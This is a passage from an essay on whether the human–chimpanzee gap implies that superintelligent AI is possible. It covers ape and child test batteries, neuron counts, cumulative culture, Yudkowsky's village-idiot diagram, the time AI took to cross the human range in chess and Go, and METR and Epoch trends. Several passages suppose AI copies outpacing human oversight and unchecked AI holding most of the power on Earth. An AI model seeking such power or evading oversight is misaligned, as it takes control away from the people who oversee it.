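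Some animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one test, the animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If it sees a mixed pair first, it has to choose a mixed pair. Apes and baboons have passed versions of this test. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by picking the display that looks about as varied as the first.

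An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this explanation. All four learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the number of icons in the sample to two, which hardly affected the people. The baboons did as well as before when the icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. We can see why by measuring variety as entropy, in bits. Identical icons have an entropy of 0, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, but two different icons have only $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, which is much harder to tell from 0. An animal that understood "different" should not have found two icons harder than sixteen.

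Two baboons are a very small sample, and other researchers read the wider evidence differently. Wasserman, whose research group ran some of the experiments that Penn and colleagues rely on, replied in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that they may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Another commentary, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argues that it is premature to trace the whole gap to a single trait, and that the gap looks like a break only because all our closest relatives have died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see several smaller steps between chimpanzees and ourselves. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which species survived, which makes it a strange unit for measuring minds smarter than ours.

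The two sides are closer than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. Darwin thought the difference was immense, and after answering their critics, Penn and colleagues concluded that their view was closer to his than to those of many of their contemporaries. But whether the difference is one of degree or of kind matters for the argument about AI. If humans are further along a dimension that chimpanzees are also on, it is natural to ask how much further the dimension goes. If humans instead have an ability that chimpanzees lack, we can infer from the gap that one such ability exists, but not whether there is another that we lack.

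### Children and apes on the same tests

The most direct way to compare individual humans with individual apes is to give them the same tests. Adult humans would do far better than chimpanzees on most of them, but adults have also had decades of language and usually years of school. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) therefore compared 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but not read, with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre and had grown up in close contact with people.

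Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as finding hidden food or judging quantities, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues' rival hypothesis was that humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, in which case the children should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks.

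| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, average** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward that changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **Social tasks, average** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86% | 10% | 7% |
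| Seeing what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children were far ahead on the social ones, as the rival hypothesis predicted. However, the social average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and one group consists of a single task, learning by watching, with only three trials. Without it, the children's average would be about 69% and the chimpanzees' about 49%, so the lead would shrink from 38 points to 20. The task is still relevant, because a species would need to learn by watching to build up knowledge over generations.

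Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may instead be better at understanding unseen causes in general, of which other people's intentions are one example. The children also did better on the physical tasks that required them to work out a hidden cause before acting, such as what was making a noise. This interpretation would fit quite well with the view of Penn and colleagues.

The tie does not show that humans and chimpanzees are equally good at reasoning about the physical world. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and their brains had many years of growth ahead. A general intelligence that develops slowly might not show at that age. Testing older humans would not solve the problem, because they have learned a great deal from other people, so no age gives a clean comparison.

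The tests may also fail to detect differences in intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and found, to their surprise, that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If a test can't distinguish a chimpanzee from a macaque or a raven, similar scores for a chimpanzee and a toddler are weak evidence that the two are equally intelligent.

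We also can't cleanly separate the ability to learn from others and the ability to solve problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans of the Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, with those of the Bornean species, which is more solitary. The Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues suggest that when animals can learn a lot from their neighbours, evolution favours better learners, which are also better at solving problems alone.

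### Neuron counts

Brains let us compare species without giving them tests, and neuron counts form a ratio scale. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*. Humans therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

The total number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in ours. Almost all of them were in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which plays a large part in reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion, while ours has about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues take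 this as support for the idea that intelligence depends on the neurons in the cortex rather than the total.

Humans probably have the most cortical neurons of any animal, but *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons as humans in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. More recently, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale, compared with an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion. They argue that the older method greatly overestimated the numbers for whales in general. They examined half of one brain from one species, so the pilot whale's neurons still need to be recounted.

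According to figures from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas or orangutans. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and that only the total is remarkable.

Human neuron counts are also less certain than people tend to assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the well-known figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men, a sample consistent with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, which barely overlaps the first range.

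*The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies that each found differences of 100% or more between individuals in the number of cortical neurons. In one, the counts ran from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of this variation may be measurement error. But if much of it is real, some people have twice as many cortical neurons as others, which is about the ratio between an average human and a gorilla. Nobody has noticed a gap in ability between people as large as the one between humans and gorillas. So either the organisation of neurons matters a great deal, or something else has magnified the effects of a fairly small difference between human and gorilla brains.

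### Cumulative culture

Many anthropologists think cumulative culture magnified the gap between humans and other animals. Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and add to over generations. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, describes this as a threshold, which a species crosses when the behaviour it passes on becomes more sophisticated than anything one individual could devise alone in a lifetime, however intelligent.

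In the last 60,000 years, humans have spread to a wider range of habitats than any other land species. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) observes that people often explain this by our greater brainpower. The paper grants that we may be smarter than other animals, but argues that no person is nearly smart enough to work out everything needed to survive in even one habitat. Foragers depend on tools and local knowledge they learned from others.

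In *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, Robert Boyd illustrates this with Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition through two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit had been raising children in the same area for centuries. There is no reason to think the sailors were less intelligent than the Inuit, but they didn't know how to live there, and two years was not enough time to learn.

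History provides a similar comparison on a larger scale. Our species is around 200,000 years old, but people have farmed for only about 12,000 years and written for about 5,000. As far as we know, the people who lived shortly before farming had brains much like ours. Yet the gap between what they could do and what we can do is enormous, and little of it can be due to a difference in individual intelligence. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, go further. Until recently, they write, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. (A termite mound is a fairly impressive building.)

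The cleanest test would be to raise a person without access to what other people know, which would be unethical. The psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, quoted by Penn and colleagues, guess that a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn and colleagues disagree, because they think language and culture cannot fully explain the difference between human and animal minds.

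Real cases of isolated children don't settle the question. Commenters on *How Smart Are Humans?* discuss Genie, an American girl whose family kept her in isolation until she was 13. Some researchers estimated that at 14 she had a mental age of between five and eight. But she had also been severely abused, and in other cases the child may have been disabled from birth, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from isolation itself.

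Culture can't be the whole explanation either. The apes in the study by Herrmann and colleagues had lived among people for years and still learned almost nothing from watching a demonstration. A human alone on a desert island has a brain that could learn physics but nobody to learn it from, while a chimpanzee in a library has physics books but can't learn from them. Each would achieve very little without what the other has, so we can't divide human achievement into a percentage due to brains and a percentage due to culture, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

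### How a small difference can have large effects

A toy model shows how accumulation could turn a small difference in ability into a huge difference in achievement. Let $K_t$ be how much a group knows in generation $t$. Suppose that each generation retains a fraction $r$ of what the last one knew and works out a fixed amount $a$ from scratch. It also discovers a further $bK_t$, because existing knowledge helps people find more. Then

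$$K_{t+1} = (r + b)K_t + a.$$

If $r + b$ is less than 1, knowledge levels off at $a/(1 - r - b)$, because each generation eventually loses as much as it discovers. If $r + b$ is greater than 1, knowledge keeps growing.

Suppose two species are equally good at working things out from scratch, so they have the same $a$, but $r + b$ is 0.98 for one and 1.02 for the other. The first species' knowledge never exceeds $50a$. The second species' knowledge, starting from nothing, reaches about $138{,}000a$ after 400 generations, or some 10,000 years. That is more than 2,700 times the first species' limit, although the two differ by only about 4% in how well they keep and build on knowledge.

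By contrast, doubling $a$ for the first species, so that its members are twice as inventive on their own, only doubles the level at which its knowledge plateaus.

The numbers are invented, and real knowledge doesn't come in units or grow this smoothly. But if something like this happened to our ancestors, humans may be less far above chimpanzees in individual intelligence than our spacecraft suggest. This weakens the argument from chimpanzees that intelligence varies widely enough for a machine to be AI++. Our history would also show that a species can become overwhelmingly more powerful than another without being vastly more intelligent, if it has the right kind of advantage. So a machine might not need to be AI++ to become far more powerful than us.

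The gap probably opened gradually rather than at a single threshold. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes our ape ancestor as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for its tools. On this view, dependence on culture grew over a very long time. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, summarising Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, describes how brains and culture could have driven each other's growth. Better ways of preparing food allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains, and bigger brains could make use of more culture. If so, culture caused some of the difference in individual intelligence.

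### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses these facts to question whether smarter animals generally dominate less intelligent ones, as the second species argument suggests AI could dominate us. Its author, who claims no expertise, objects that humans are a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the leopards' future, and leopards sometimes kill them. The post suggests that what counts is being on the right side of a qualitative divide between humans and other animals. There might be another such divide between us and AI, but the author sees no reason to be even 90% confident of that.

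Chimpanzees seem far more intelligent than mice, as ants do compared with scale insects. Neither chimpanzees nor mice have much cumulative culture, so it can't explain the gap between them. That gap is therefore better evidence for wide variation in individual intelligence than anything humans have built. But it also suggests that without accumulated knowledge, even a large lead in intelligence gives an animal little control over the world.

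*How Smart Are Humans?* draws a more reassuring conclusion, that we might end up with "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". It considers the possibility that humans have an inborn capacity for complex language, which other species lack, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps 1.5 times. (This number is only illustrative, because no existing scale of intelligence would give it a meaning.) The post presents this as roughly consistent with what we observe. Language would then be a step that a species can take only once, so a machine could not repeat it to get as far ahead of us as we are of monkeys.

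One commenter replies that if our advantage comes from passing on knowledge, AI should have a much bigger advantage, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Training an outstanding expert takes decades and often fails, but a trained AI can be copied exactly. The commenter adds that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever made the difference. Culture took off quickly compared with the pace of evolution, so it presumably did so soon after our ancestors became barely capable of it. It would be a coincidence if the first species to cross that threshold were also close to the best possible.

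In the toy model, a machine that never forgot would have an $r$ of 1, and one that read everything might have a higher $b$ than ours. But humans are already past the threshold above which knowledge grows. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* argues that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI can only do it faster. Another thinks it is not obvious how much accumulating knowledge better would add, compared with accumulating it at all. A rival that was only faster could still be formidable, even if people would eventually have made all its discoveries themselves.

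*How Smart Are Humans?* accepts that unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on Earth, because they could be copied and run faster. But it argues that the source of this advantage matters, since people could refuse to let many copies interact freely and would have no such option with a single overwhelming mind. A critic answers that a group of AIs that is collectively far smarter than any group of humans would be about as hard to oversee as one brilliant AI. Both could be right at different times, because people would lose the option of keeping the copies apart once somebody connected them.

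A third argument is that the gap between humans and a far more capable AI would be smaller, in an important way, than the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Humans solve problems that chimpanzees would never solve, even with unlimited time, unless they evolved into something else. Some people suggest that such an AI would only be faster at problems humans would solve eventually. Some of them add that human thought is already universal, so there is nothing higher to reach.

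We are badly placed to check whether some problems are as far beyond us as algebra is beyond chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't solve an equation, and it also has no idea that equations exist. If there were such problems for us, we should not expect to be able to list them, so our failure to think of any is very little evidence that they don't exist, and no evidence that they do. The chimpanzee's case shows that a mind can be unaware of what it is missing, but it doesn't show that ours is missing anything.

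## How wide the human range is, and how fast AI has crossed it

The width of the human range, from the least able people to the most able, affects how much warning we would get before a machine outdid everyone. Suppose a machine becomes as intelligent as an ordinary person in 2040 and keeps improving at a steady rate. It will soon pass the smartest people too if they are only a little above ordinary ones, but it could take decades if they are a long way above.

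In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander imagines AI reaching the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If the human range is narrow, he writes, AI could reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and of Einstein on 2 January. Nobody could study how human-level machines behave, or pass laws about them, in a day. If crossing that range took decades, people could use the time to learn from machines that were useful but couldn't outwit the smartest humans.

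### The village idiot and Einstein

The best-known argument for a narrow range comes from Yudkowsky. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contains three diagrams of the scale of intelligence. In the one he defends, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end of a line that continues to the right, with the two humans side by side. Another puts the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which he says is how the scale looks in everyday life because we only deal with other people. The third evenly spaces a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average person, a professor, a "transhuman" (an enhanced person) and Einstein. Some academics seem to picture the scale this way, an observation Yudkowsky credits to Carl Shulman.

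Yudkowsky put humans close together on the scale of intelligence because their brains have the same design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though Einstein may have had a few minor genetic improvements. In Yudkowsky's view, the two differ far less from each other in design than either does from a chimpanzee.

He extended the line because he thinks human brains are badly suited to science. Evolution shaped them for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes all our concentration. He also calculates that if an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a month of waking hours has room for 5,760 of them. The calculation doesn't prove much, because most of the work behind an insight comes before those five minutes. His examples of minds at the far right come from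 science fiction, such as a computer the size of Jupiter, and he concedes that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram, saying Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap between people who grew up imagining planet-sized brains and people who didn't.

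A simpler explanation is that the line has no units, so the two men may have had different measures in mind. Einstein belongs next to the village idiot if the line measures how much brain designs differ, but far to the right of both the village idiot and the chimpanzee if it measures contributions to physics, since neither of them has made any. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from a group that researches the future of AI, distinguishes how well a mind performs from how hard it would be to build a machine that performs as well. We need to know how hard the machine would be to build to predict how long AI will take to cross the human range.

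### Why similar brains don't imply a quick crossing

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the argument from similar brains fails. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that share one design. Some can go hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely crawl. Someone building their first car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest of these, might expect it to go very fast soon after it catches up with the slowest one, because the slow and fast rocket cars are so similar.

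But a rocket car may be slow only because its fuel tank is broken. A mechanic could fix it in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, whereas getting from a home-made car to a rocket car might take two centuries. Similarly, the least able people may have a faulty copy of a very good design, and building an AI that matches their performance doesn't mean its developers have that design.

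Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, the most important thing about a brain. She replied that this was her point, since brains can look alike and still differ in the ways that matter.

She also argues that we should expect people to vary in intelligence no matter how hard it is to improve on the human brain. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection takes time to remove them. We can learn from the resulting variation how easily a brain can go wrong, but very little about how to design a better one. So the similarity of human brains is no good reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, though that doesn't mean it will cross slowly.

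### How much people differ in what they can do

AI Impacts argues that the range of human performance is wide compared with the range below it. For example, William Shockley found in a 1957 study that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These comparisons leave out most of the population, since people who enter mathematics competitions or work in laboratories are usually above average.

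Differences in people's results are weaker evidence about their intelligence than about their performance. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and non-cognitive skills may explain some of the differences. The questions in the Putnam math competition are also so hard that an entrant with mathematical ability can score zero.

A task that is new to everyone would be a fairer test. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, found a study of how many trials it took to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Chimpanzees needed 1,310, children aged four to six needed 760 and the best humans needed 138. The gap between the best humans and the children (622 trials) was slightly larger than the gap between the children and the chimpanzees (550). But young children are a poor stand-in for the least able adults, and this is only one task.

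Slate Star Codex considers the possibility that Hofstadter was right about the diagram. On an invented scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale now lies within the human range. If AI starts at zero and gains 4 points a year, it reaches the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5 and Einstein after 50, so it takes 37.5 years to cross the human range.

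But a wide range wouldn't be entirely reassuring. If evolution took humans so far beyond other apes in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He noted in 2017 that AI didn't seem to work this way, because each better chess program or self-driving car took a lot of effort. The comparison looks better now that developers have improved language models largely by using more computing power and data. Even so, they have tended to need ever larger increases in both to get the same improvement.

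### How long machines took at particular tasks

AI Impacts has compiled histories of how long machines took to go from weak human performance to roughly the best.

| Task | Weak human level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 20 |
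| Classifying photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess is the best-documented case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when a program was rated about 800, a beginner's level. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was at 2851. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) had put the time from beginner level to Kasparov's level at about four decades.

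After programs passed the best human, their ratings kept rising at about the same rate. They gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 points a year from then until July 2020, when the top program was rated 3558. The early ratings are rough, and computer and human ratings may not be fully comparable, but there is no sign that programs rushed through the human range or stalled at the top of it.

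In Go, AI crossed the last part of the human range much faster than the rest. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. As late as September 2015, according to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2017 because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player that May, and by October a new version was winning 89 of 100 games against the May version. The change would have seemed very sudden to anyone who started watching when programs reached professional level.

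The dates for draughts and StarCraft are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia and warns that the accounts there conflict. Its end date is the year the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley, who withdrew because of cancer after six drawn games. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a player ranked about 13th on the professional circuit. That win doesn't show that AlphaStar was better than the best human, and the comparison also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can.

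Classifying photographs is the one fast crossing in the table, but the measured human range is probably too narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, who had five guesses at the contents of each photograph. Their median accuracy was 81%. A program passed that level in 2012, and in 2015 another reached 95.5%, compared with 94.9% for the better of two trained people. Nobody does this for a living or competes at it, so we don't know how well a human champion would do.

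Even a short stretch near the top can take a long time. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looks at programs that detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The first, in 1996, was already close to the average eye specialist, but no program clearly matched specialists until 2016. (Johnson describes this as taking about ten years, although the dates are twenty years apart.)

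These tasks are not a fair sample. A commenter on Slate Star Codex points out that we hold contests between people and computers only when both have a chance of winning, so nobody races a computer at compiling spreadsheets. Calculators surpassed every human at arithmetic almost as soon as they existed, but AI Impacts didn't investigate arithmetic. It's also hard to date the start of a crossing when researchers have compared programs only with experts, a problem that affected *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

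How long AI takes to cross the human range also depends on the method. Early chess programs checked every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and looking one move further multiplies the number of positions to check. As another commenter on Slate Star Codex explains, this meant that the programs' search depth grew only steadily while computers got exponentially faster. AlphaGo spent much less time on hopeless moves. These histories are good evidence that AI need not cross the human range almost instantly, but we can't infer from them that a more general machine would need decades.

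### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the diagram's "tiny gap" was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that it was still "less than 7%" of AI's 75-year journey, and that he had won a bet against people who took the other side. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

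Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years. That is quick compared with the history of AI, but slow compared with Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier prediction, in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that AI would at some point shoot far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. For anyone preparing for more capable AI, the five years matter more than the 7%, because five years gives a government time to pass laws, which a weekend would not.

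If AI only reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it had been crossing the human range for little more than a year at the time of the exchange, and it was too early to say that the crossing would be slow. But people who think AI reached that level earlier, perhaps with GPT-4 in 2023 or before, could reasonably say that it had already spent longer within the human range than the diagram suggested.

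It soon became clear that people had taken the diagram to make two different claims:

- **How long the crossing takes.** AI will get from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly.
- **How much room lies above.** The space beyond Einstein is vast compared with the differences among people.

One person was puzzled by Yudkowsky's concession, having always thought the diagram was about the space above Einstein, on which recent AI systems provide little evidence. Someone who had criticised Yudkowsky for being wrong then withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky replied that they didn't need to. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that his concession wasn't about the space above.

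Draughts and chess show that neither claim implies the other. Programs took about four decades to cross the human range in draughts. Then in 2007 researchers proved that a game between two perfect players ends in a draw. Tinsley had drawn six games in a row against Chinook, so even a perfect player might have had trouble beating him. Programs also took decades to cross the human range in chess, but their ratings then rose by more than 600 points. So we can infer almost nothing from a slow crossing about how far programs can surpass the best humans.

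The concession therefore weakens the case for expecting little warning, but not the case for AI++. The diagram was never very strong evidence for AI++, because Yudkowsky drew the line as far to the right as he thought it should go.

### Why language models might be slow to cross

One explanation for the slower crossing is that language models learn from human text. Developers first train them to predict what people wrote, so they quickly learn to produce the sort of text people write. The internet has much more text by ordinary people than by geniuses, and picking out or creating the best material is hard. Chess and Go programs can generate their own training games because the rules determine who won, but no such rule determines whether an essay is wise. If this explanation is right, AI should reach the human range quickly and then slow down because of how developers train it, not because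 Einstein is far above the village idiot.

A critic of this explanation pointed to measures such as METR's time horizons, which had kept rising with no obvious slowdown. A defender of the explanation replied that the right comparison was with training, when a model goes from random output to something like human ability in a few months, whereas each further advance needs new research. They disagree partly about what counts as slow, because progress could be steady from one model to the next and still be far slower than progress within a single training run.

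Another explanation is that knowledge can substitute for reasoning. A student who has memorised the solutions to ten thousand problems may do as well in an exam as a brighter student who works everything out. Language models have read far more than any person, including many worked examples. If that makes up for weaker reasoning, their test results could be moving slowly up the human range while their reasoning is still below it. Supporters of this view note that a person improves much more than a program does from a thousand games of chess or Go.

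The comparison with chess and Go is weaker than it looks. Programs can play so many games against themselves that researchers have had little reason to make them learn from only a few. Their networks are also far smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data. We also probably can't separate knowledge from reasoning so neatly, because knowing how to solve problems may be a large part of intelligence.

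If either explanation is right, the diagram could still be correct about a machine that thinks more like people do. But if today's AI works too differently from us to count as evidence against the diagram, we can't use the diagram to predict how fast today's AI will improve.

### The record up to late 2026

Two series of measurements let us check whether progress slowed after 2024, when Yudkowsky thinks AI reached the village idiot's level. The first, from METR, tracks each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos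 Preview at at least 16 hours.

The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The faster rate is uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80% of the time. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they can't show how much further the best models of late 2026 have gone.

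The second series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and o1, from December 2024, a score of 142.3. According to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI model scored 167 in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 16 points in the 21 months before o1's release and about 25 points in the 21 months after it. (Epoch's figures for older models vary slightly from one edition to another.)

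Neither series slowed down after 2024. This counts against the prediction that progress would nearly stop once models had learned what they could from human text, at least when we compare successive models.

But we can't use either series to time the crossing, because neither shows where the village idiot or Einstein would score. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a task's length is a poor guide to how much intelligence it requires. A person of average ability can keep a building project going for months but might be unable to solve a ten-minute puzzle. Epoch's index ranks models by their performance on its benchmarks, but a rise of 25 points could cover a small part of the human range or most of it.

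### One crossing or many

The diagram treats AI as a single point moving along a line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even the familiar graph of intelligence growing exponentially relies on this picture, since we have to rank intelligences before we can plot them on an axis. When abilities are uneven, AI crosses the human range separately for each one. Machines passed the best humans at arithmetic decades ago and at chess in 2006, but they still do badly at some things most adults do easily.

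A machine can therefore appear to stay within the human range without having human-like ability at anything. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of self-driving cars in 2017, which seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best. They had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but were much worse at coping with ice or animals running into the road. Alexander still found it surprising that very good and very bad abilities so often averaged out to near human level.

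Part of the answer may be that a machine's weaknesses matter more as it gets better. A driver who is perfect except on ice is still dangerous in winter, and faster reflexes won't help much. Similarly, a machine can improve a lot at what it already does well while its overall performance hardly changes. If developers then fix the one thing it does badly, the machine may go from worse than most people to better than everyone in a single step.

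Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, makes a related point about the phrase "human-level AI". If different skills develop at different rates, the first AI that can do everything an average person can do will be far better than us at many of those things.

This makes it harder to say how much warning we would get. People have already had years of experience with AI that is useful and beats experts at some tasks, which is more warning than anyone would have expected from the diagram. But if AI falls short of people at a dangerous task only because it lacks one ability, such as sticking to a plan for months, the warning time depends on how long that ability takes to develop. That could be quick even if AI has crossed the human range slowly in every case so far.

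## How much more a far more capable mind could do

Chalmers defines AI++ by how far its intelligence exceeds ours, but his definition doesn't cover what it could do with the extra intelligence. It could not add up a restaurant bill more accurately than a careful waiter does, for example. How much it could achieve depends on how it was better than us and on which tasks that kind of improvement helps with.

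### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the word more broadly than Chalmers did and distinguished three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields.
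- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the way it thinks.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading group notes on the book *Superintelligence*, compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker. You can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones.

Speed is the easiest advantage to reason about because time has a unit. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could write a five-year doctoral thesis in about four and a half hours. To that mind, a teacup dropped from one metre would seem to fall for an hour and a quarter. It would find it extremely tedious to deal with people or anything else that moves at ordinary speed.

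Bostrom illustrated collective superintelligence with an imaginary planet that has our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, and he expected new ideas to come very quickly. But discovery may grow more slowly than the number of minds. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims to have counted significant scientific advances from 1800 to 2000 and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The number of scientists probably grew by about the same factor, so the total hardly changed.

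The commenter blames the way science is organised, since nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of what other scientists write. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), thinks the easy discoveries ran out. The first graphene experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking several flawless sheets and destroying the surface they sat on. If the second commenter is right, the extra scientists were still useful, because without them progress would have slowed as the problems got harder. The 700,000 geniuses would presumably use up the easy discoveries even faster.

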